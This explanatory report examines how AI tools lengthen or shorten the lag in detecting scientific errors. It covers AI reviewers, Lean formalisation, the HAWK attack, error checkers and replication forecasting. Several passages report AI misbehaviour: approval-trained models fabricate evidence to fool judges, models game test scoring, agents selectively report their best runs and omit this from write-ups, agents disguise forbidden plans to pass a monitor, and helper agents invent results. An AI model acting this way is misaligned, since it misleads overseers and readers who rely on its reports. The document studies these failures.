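In all three cases, the models gave barely more correct answers than before training. The trained reading models argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges had to rely on running tests, which faulty programs often passed. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

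When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled judges far less often. This supports the reply that objective tests can replace judges, at least where such tests exist.

The experiment is weaker evidence about scientific papers. Its models were tiny by current standards, and its judges had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, which is too little time to read it properly. Peer reviewers usually spend much longer on a manuscript. The programming reward also copied the judges' known weakness, so it's not very surprising that the model learned to exploit it. The experiment shows that the mechanism works on hurried judges, but the size of the effect could be quite different for careful ones.

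Later tests have used much stronger models, but mostly without comparing the same model before and after approval training. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test, more often than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Anthropic's Fable model beat the human record by 7.6%, but its entries mixed real improvements with exploits of the rules, and people had to regrade them by hand.

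These results show that strong models still sometimes optimize for the score instead of the goal. Both tasks had automatic scoring, so the results don't show that approval training is the cause. If anything, they suggest that objective tests, like human judges, can be exploited.

### Agents that did research and wrote it up

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to invent a way of training language models that worked as well as one in a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. Allowing for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from the human method in the paper. Fable's method achieved no improvement.

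The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, and picking the best of such runs can make a useless method look good by luck. If a method's score typically varies by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its average. Both models recognised the problem in their logs, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". But Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had drawn on.

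This is the most direct evidence so far that AI-written research can contain errors that are hard to detect. Owen and Bye say the descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Epoch's staff could read the logs, but a peer reviewer with only the paper would have no way to count the missing runs.

However, this result comes from two models on one task, and human researchers also report their best runs. Epoch did not measure how often people would have done that on the same task. Newer models, which had probably seen the original paper in training, scored better but still fell short of it. The most successful, GPT-6 Astra, evidently drew on the paper but did not mention it.

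In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found weak research but no such misreporting. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

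The agents did all the engineering, and the ideas they proposed were much like the researchers' own first attempts. But they tested those ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and abandoned the ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method would work. If people believed an unsound negative result like this, it could last a long time, because it would discourage the research that would overturn it.

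The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence did not support them. Helper agents misreported or invented results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Most of the 12 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected worse.

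The two tests' results may differ because Epoch's agents had a number to beat, which gave them a reason to rerun experiments until they got lucky. With so few projects, the difference could also be due to chance or the choice of model. The reviewers in the second test had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. This could have made them harsher, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

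### Research with a score to aim for

Agents do much better when the problem is fixed and has a clear score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). It is newer than the models in the two tests above, so their weak results may soon be out of date, though *TasteVal* didn't test choosing a question or writing a paper.

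The Anthropic fellowship study of ten faults in language models also compared agents with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

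For the detection lag, the safeguards in that study matter more than the contest. As in preregistration, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results and couldn't change the paper later. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected any method whose description was materially wrong or incomplete.

In eight attempts, agents also disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it, although none of these attempts ranked in the top three for its fault. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

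The study also gives some support to the worry that copies of one model will make the same mistakes. On the problem of models flattering users, 98% of the agents' methods took the same basic approach, which came from an earlier paper. The agents could read one another's results, so some of this was sensible copying. But if the earlier paper had contained a subtle flaw, nearly all of the methods might have inherited it.

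### How well AI reviewers judge papers

AI reviewers can write criticism that experts value. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

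The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their points were ones no human reviewer had raised. They often misunderstood a specialty's conventions, lost track of material in long papers and exaggerated minor problems.

These ratings don't measure how many errors the AI reviewers missed, because the scientists rated only the points that a reviewer had raised. A flaw that every reviewer overlooked didn't lower anyone's score, so a reviewer could score very well by finding only the obvious problems.

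The similarity between AI reviewers is more worrying. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers' limit of five points each may explain some of the overlap, since it probably pushed them towards the most obvious points. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of catching a hard error. At least one of three reviewers would catch it about 27% of the time if their blind spots were unrelated, but only 10% of the time if their blind spots were identical.

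Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found the same pattern in AI reviewers' scores. They compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. (Computer science conferences review full papers and serve much the same purpose as journals.) AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. AI reviewers also tended to reuse phrases. One Claude reviewer used the phrase "how does the method handle" in more than a fifth of its reviews.

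Human scores predicted which papers the conference accepted better than AI scores did. In a pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the human scores, because they helped determine the decisions.

Agreement with human reviewers is also a weak test of an AI reviewer. NeurIPS, another AI conference, twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. So an AI reviewer could disagree with human reviewers and still be right.

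AI reviewers are often too generous, though this depends on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities (2026)* found that AI reviewers gave higher ratings than people did. Meta's Llama model used phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews, compared with 16 of 50 for a GPT model and 44 of 192 human reviews. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review? (2026)* found that, across 300 ICLR submissions, Google's Gemini was generous, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic rated ordinary papers much as people did. Unlike the human reviewers, none of the three models separated the best accepted papers from the rest.

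Kirgis and colleagues saw how a lenient reviewer can mislead an agent. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool, recommended accepting drafts of both papers that the experts later rejected. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, yet both agents cited the Stanford tool's favourable verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)* also concludes that the Stanford tool can't be trusted on its own. The stricter tool may not be any better at telling good papers from bad, because a tool that rejects everything would also have been right about these two.

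AI reviewers also accepted up to 18% of fabricated papers in *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), often despite flagging concerns about integrity.

### How widely people use AI to review

Use of AI reviewers has grown faster than the evidence about them. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence supplied an AI review for all 22,977 main submissions, in addition to human reviews. The medical journal *NEJM AI* is trying AI reviews in a fast-track process. Many other AI reviews are unofficial. Baumann and colleagues used labels from an AI-text detector, which classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that researchers use AI to help with peer review even where journals caution against it.

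One reason is the number of papers. Submissions to ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AI tools make papers quicker to write, but the field was also booming, so we can't tell how much of the growth the tools caused. Finding reviewers is hard elsewhere too. The Scholarly Kitchen guest post *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) says that most people who answer an editor's request decline it, so a reviewer's willingness often matters more than their expertise.

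The organisers of ICML 2026 randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a complete ban on language models or a rule that allowed limited help (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Under the limited rule, reviewers could use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Acceptance rates were almost the same under the two rules, at 27.0% and 26.5%.

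In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted a use it prohibited. The true figures could be higher, since reviewers may not have wanted to confess and most didn't answer the survey.

Reassuringly, allowing limited AI help in the trial did not change which papers were accepted. The trial can't show whether reviewers caught more or fewer errors, because nobody knew which papers were unsound. It also compared two rules for human reviewers, so it didn't test replacing them.

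### Invented references and retracted sources

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked two versions of ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and checked the references. The older model had invented 55% of them and the newer one 18%. Models have improved since, and many can now search the web, but invented references still appear in published papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and found about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them.

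That is only about 1% of the papers, and a false reference doesn't make a paper's main result wrong. But a quick search shows whether a cited work exists, and several reviewers had presumably read each of these papers. In the worked example, reviewers were assumed to catch 80% of easy errors. If overloaded reviewers don't check references at all, they will miss easy errors as well as hard ones.

Chatbots can also pass on claims from real but unreliable papers. In a study reported in 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked a small ChatGPT model to assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or were subject to serious public concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant problem, and the model gave most of the papers high marks. When the team asked whether specific claims from such papers were true, the model tended to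 agree about two-thirds of the time.

This resembles the problem of saved copies, because a model may have learned from a paper's text before the retraction, or from the many later articles that cite it without a warning. A chatbot that checked each source against a list of retractions could avoid much of the problem, so the result for this model doesn't show a permanent limit. Without such a check, a chatbot could lengthen the correction lag by repeating a retracted claim without a reference for people to look up.

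### Has anyone measured the lag for AI-assisted papers?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the detection lag for papers written with AI. The experiments above can't provide one, because they count errors that the researchers could recognise almost at once. Wen and colleagues had the right answers, Epoch had the agents' logs, and Kirgis and colleagues had reviewers who had spent months on the same questions, all advantages that ordinary readers lack. The experiments show that AI tools make errors that a hurried or poorly informed judge would miss, but not how long such errors would go undetected in print.

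It is also too early to measure the lag from published papers. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so papers written with it are at most about four years old, and agents that can produce a whole paper are newer. The elderly priming finding stood for 16 years, so an AI-assisted paper with a flaw that took as long to detect would still look sound today.

Right-censoring would make the lag look short, and it could also hide the difference that researchers want to measure. Suppose readers find one group's errors at a rate of 20% a year and another group's at 5% a year, the rates for easy and hard errors in the worked example. A study follows both groups for three years after publication and looks only at the errors found in that time.

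| | Easy errors (20% a year) | Hard errors (5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| True median detection lag | 3.1 years | 13.5 years |
| Share found within three years | 49% | 14% |
| Median lag among those found | 1.25 years | 1.44 years |

The true medians differ by more than ten years, but the study would find a difference of just over two months. The share of flawed papers caught within three years differs clearly, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many remain uncaught.

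Early retractions could make it look as if AI shortens the lag. The first AI-assisted papers that journals retract will often be those with obvious signs of carelessness, such as invented references or leftover chatbot phrases, which readers can spot soon after publication. A paper with a subtle error and accurate references wouldn't yet appear in the retraction data.

Researchers would also struggle to tell which papers to count. Many authors don't say how they used AI, and detectors make mistakes. In their ICML study, Kim and colleagues cite a test in which detectors often labelled human-written reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished the text. The same mistake in a study of papers would group together careful authors who wanted help with their English and authors who let an agent do the analysis, and the second group's errors might last longest.

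## Can AI tools shorten the lag?

Researchers can also use language models to search the literature for errors, including errors that long predate the models. This works best where someone can quickly check what the model finds, as in mathematics, and worst where only a new experiment can settle the question.

### Proofs that a computer can check

No mathematician can verify every result that new work depends on, so most trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, can remove it, but someone first has to translate the proof into Lean's formal language.

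Translating a result into a formal language such as Lean can itself expose an error. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) shows that a stability result in a 2006 particle physics paper is wrong, 20 years after it was published.

Translating proofs into formal languages such as Lean used to be too slow for routine use, but AI systems now do much of it. According to Scientific American, one system turned a published proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean, working only from the paper. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) provide a broader test in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They translated by hand the main theorems, but not the proofs, of 50 papers from a leading journal, and released them in August 2026. Within seven weeks, outside groups had used AI to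 produce Lean proofs of 40.

Before the release, the team had AI models audit the 50 statements and checked the findings by hand. Seven of the published theorems were false as written because the papers had left out an assumption, and nearly all of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem published in 2021 states that a certain positive number is at most a multiple of log ℓ. This is impossible if ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then zero, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2.

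The audits also found mistakes in 11 of the team's own translations, although people had already reviewed them carefully. Such mistakes matter because Lean checks a proof only against the statement it is given, so it can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Even a correct translation of the theorem may leave the written proof unchecked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

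Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. One step of the written proof assumes control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who borrowed the stronger step from the written proof would be relying on a result that this Lean code had not verified.

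### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers built it to withstand future quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. It survived two years of expert review, and NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the schemes that advanced on 14 May 2026.

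On 28 July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to attack HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

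To break HAWK, an attacker has to work out how it hides a very regular grid of points in high-dimensional space. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that knowing a certain kind of symmetry in the grid makes an attack much faster, but they did not have a symmetry that worked against HAWK. Mythos found one, and Straznickas and Weis (2026) describe the resulting attack, which searches a grid with about half as many dimensions.

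The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to break one of the two full-strength versions of HAWK fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, a factor of about four trillion. 2¹⁰⁸ operations is still far beyond any computer, but restoring the promised security would require keys about twice as large, which would make HAWK uncompetitive. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the designers' mathematical proof of security was correct, but they had overestimated the difficulty of the puzzle on which it relied.

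HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. They had known about the attack since June, so the full delay was at least four weeks, which is still very short by journal standards. It helped that the full attack could be run on a small test version of HAWK in under four hours on a large server.

Another of the model's results was much harder to confirm. Mythos took about a week to develop a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attack requires too much computation for anyone to run it in full, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

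It is unclear how much time the AI saved in the HAWK case. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later the same week. People would therefore probably have found the weakness eventually, though van Gent and Pulles's paper had been available for about a year and no specialist had taken the last step.

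### Errors that are visible in the paper

Most scientific errors can't be confirmed by running a program, so a person has to check each one that an AI tool flags. A useful tool must find a large share of the real errors without raising too many false alarms.

In May 2025 AI models did badly at detecting known errors in scientific papers. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested ten models on 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 flags to find one such error. In four attempts at each paper, o3 found none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1, a weaker model overall, found 44%.

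Later that year, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. They examined all 316 possible errors it flagged in 60 of those papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The checker also found 60% of 90 errors that the team had planted in other papers, about twice the share that peer reviewers caught in the earlier experiment, which used different errors.

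Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the team judged that 86 of the 263 could affect a paper's results or mislead readers. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. The people confirming the flags had built the checker, so they may have been inclined to agree with it.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into parts and spends more computing time on the difficult ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 mathematical errors from Son and colleagues' collection. The tool found 26 of them, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21.1%, which included errors in images and came from stricter grading. The errors were also public by then, so the model's training data may have included them, or the tool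 may have found them through its web search.

Google also offered the tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. In surveys, 11.6% of 124 respondents at STOC, a theory conference, said it had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 35.4% of 733 respondents said so. An error that an author fixes before publication has no detection lag. But only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of those at ICML considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and the tool sometimes marked sound proofs as wrong. The tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions, so most authors did not answer the surveys.

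*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller trial, in which a working mathematician had AI check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. He could often confirm a flag within minutes, because it is easy to check a specific case in which a lemma supposedly fails. One of the five was his own 2023 paper, in which his co-author had spotted the same mistake months earlier.

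| Study | Known errors found | Flags that were right | Who confirmed the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 21.1% of 91 | 6.1% | The papers' authors |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% of 90 (planted) | 83.2% of 316 | The study's authors |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 89.7% of 29 | Not reported | The papers' authors |
| Castillo-Ramirez | Unknown | 5 of 5 | Castillo-Ramirez |

Checkers have clearly improved since early 2025, but no study in the table gives both rates for a recent tool tested on real errors that the papers' authors confirmed.

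### Data, code and references

Rerunning a published analysis takes people a lot of time. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a project in which 347 social scientists reproduced 110 papers. AI agents can now do much of this work. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, reports that Claude Code and Codex reproduced a large share of findings from the original data and code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) shows that agents can often rebuild results without the original code. Many of the mismatches arose because the papers did not explain exactly how the researchers had filtered their data or defined their variables, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

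An AI agent could rerun a paper's code as soon as the paper appears, which might cut the detection lag for some errors from years to days. But most of the papers in SCORE had no data available for a rerun.

Agents can also be biased towards the published answer. They did slightly better overall when they had the paper as well as the data, but the paper biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. Kasirzadeh also found that subtle changes to the instructions could push agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the expected result.

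References are easier to check. Researchers at Columbia University used AI to distinguish invented references from badly formatted ones in papers indexed in PubMed. They found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

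### Predicting which claims will replicate

Rereading a paper cannot show whether an honest, competently analysed result was a fluke. An AI tool can at most estimate the chance that a claim will replicate, as SCORE's human forecasters did.

SCORE also tested three AI systems. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that none could tell claims that replicated from claims that did not. Their developers had designed them to predict the opinions of human experts, and the systems did this with modest success.

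The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article, and the main statistics where available, and had to give the probability that the claim would replicate.

The organisers graded these forecasts with the Brier score. For each claim, they subtracted the outcome (1 if it replicated, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast and squared the difference. A team's score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who knows nothing about the claims can score exactly 0.25 by forecasting 0.5 for each one. Picking forecasts at random between 0 and 1 gives about 0.33 on average.

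The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If a claim's true chance of replicating is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating or understating one's confidence makes the expected score worse.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
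| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Share of all claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Share of top-rated fifth that replicated | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Share of bottom-rated fifth that replicated | 4 points below the top fifth | 33% | 29% |

In round 1, every team did better than random numbers but worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, which scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science then released the outcomes for teams to train on, and all 15 teams in round 2 beat 0.25. The new data probably helped, but seven of the teams were also new, and the available AI models may have improved.

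Round 3 used claims from research on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had come to expect a higher replication rate than these claims had. That can explain only part of the result, because making every forecast 10 percentage points too high adds just 0.01 to the score (0.1²). The change of subject may have mattered more, or the result may have been bad luck, since there were only 41 claims and each team's top and bottom fifths held about eight each. The figures for all three rounds are slightly too favourable because they use each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known.

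Forecasts like those in round 2 could still help researchers decide what to test. About 45% of the claims in that round failed to replicate. If a funder paid for 200 replications of similar claims chosen at random, about 90 would fail. If it chose only from the lowest-rated fifth, about 134 would. The funder would expose about 50% more unsound findings on the same budget, though each replication would take as long as before.

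The organisers think scores must fall consistently below 0.20 before automated forecasts are a workable way to evaluate research. A forecaster could score about 0.20 by giving every claim a 72% or 28% chance, if those odds were accurate. SCORE's human forecasters were right about three-quarters of the time, so this target is close to what people can already do.

### False accusations and overloaded journals

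When a checker wrongly flags a formula, somebody wastes a few minutes, but a false accusation of fraud can damage a researcher's career. False accusations could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1% of papers contain fabricated data, and a tool catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest papers. Among 10,000 papers, it would flag 90 fabricated ones and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the accused authors would be innocent.

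Lacsina's *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* describes a tool that already screens cancer studies for signs of paper mills. Even if 95% of its 250,000 flags were right, 12,500 legitimate studies would be under suspicion.

Authors will also adapt to the checkers. An honest author can improve a paper by running a checker before submission and fixing the errors it finds. But if the journal then runs the same checker, it will find nothing, because any errors left are ones it can't detect. A fraudster could adjust invented data until the checker stops flagging it. Some authors already use cruder tricks. Retraction Watch reports that published papers have been found to contain instructions telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review.

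Journals already fail to act on errors that are easy to confirm. R&D World describes an analysis that found 2,810 papers with fabricated references, including 79 systematic reviews. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of these papers, and none of the notices dealt with the references. Bianchi and colleagues' checker raised more than 11,000 flags on the 2,500 papers it checked, and at its measured error rate, nearly 2,000 of those flags would be false. If tools like this shorten the detection lag but no one sorts the results, the correction lag could grow.

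HAWK avoided this problem because NIST's competition exists to find weaknesses, and the designers could withdraw their own scheme without waiting for an inquiry. OpenAI acted just as fast when it withdrew three of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them in October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. The people responsible for journal papers are rarely so ready to act. Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of the mistakes reported in it and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. This could warn readers before the journal acts, but somebody would still have to remove the false reports.

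### How to train a checker

A checker trained on approval would have the same weakness as a research assistant trained that way. Developers could instead reward it for being right about facts that don't depend on a reader's opinion, such as replication outcomes, errors planted in sound papers, and counterexamples that Lean can verify.

Developers could also have the checker attach a probability to each flag and grade those probabilities with the Brier score, which would penalize flagging everything with high confidence. A checker that assigned 90% to flags that were right only 60% of the time would average 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every flag.

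Planted errors are easy to produce, but a checker rewarded for finding them learns to find only the kinds of error that people think of planting. Rewarding a checker for predicting replication outcomes comes closest to what readers want to know, but only hundreds of those outcomes exist.

In the competition, success also seemed to depend on which outcomes a checker learned from. Teams in round 1 had hundreds of results from earlier replication projects but failed to beat 0.25. They succeeded only after training on outcomes from SCORE, the source of the round 2 claims, and many failed again when the claims came from health research. A checker for cancer biology may therefore need to learn from replications in cancer biology, which have been especially slow to produce.
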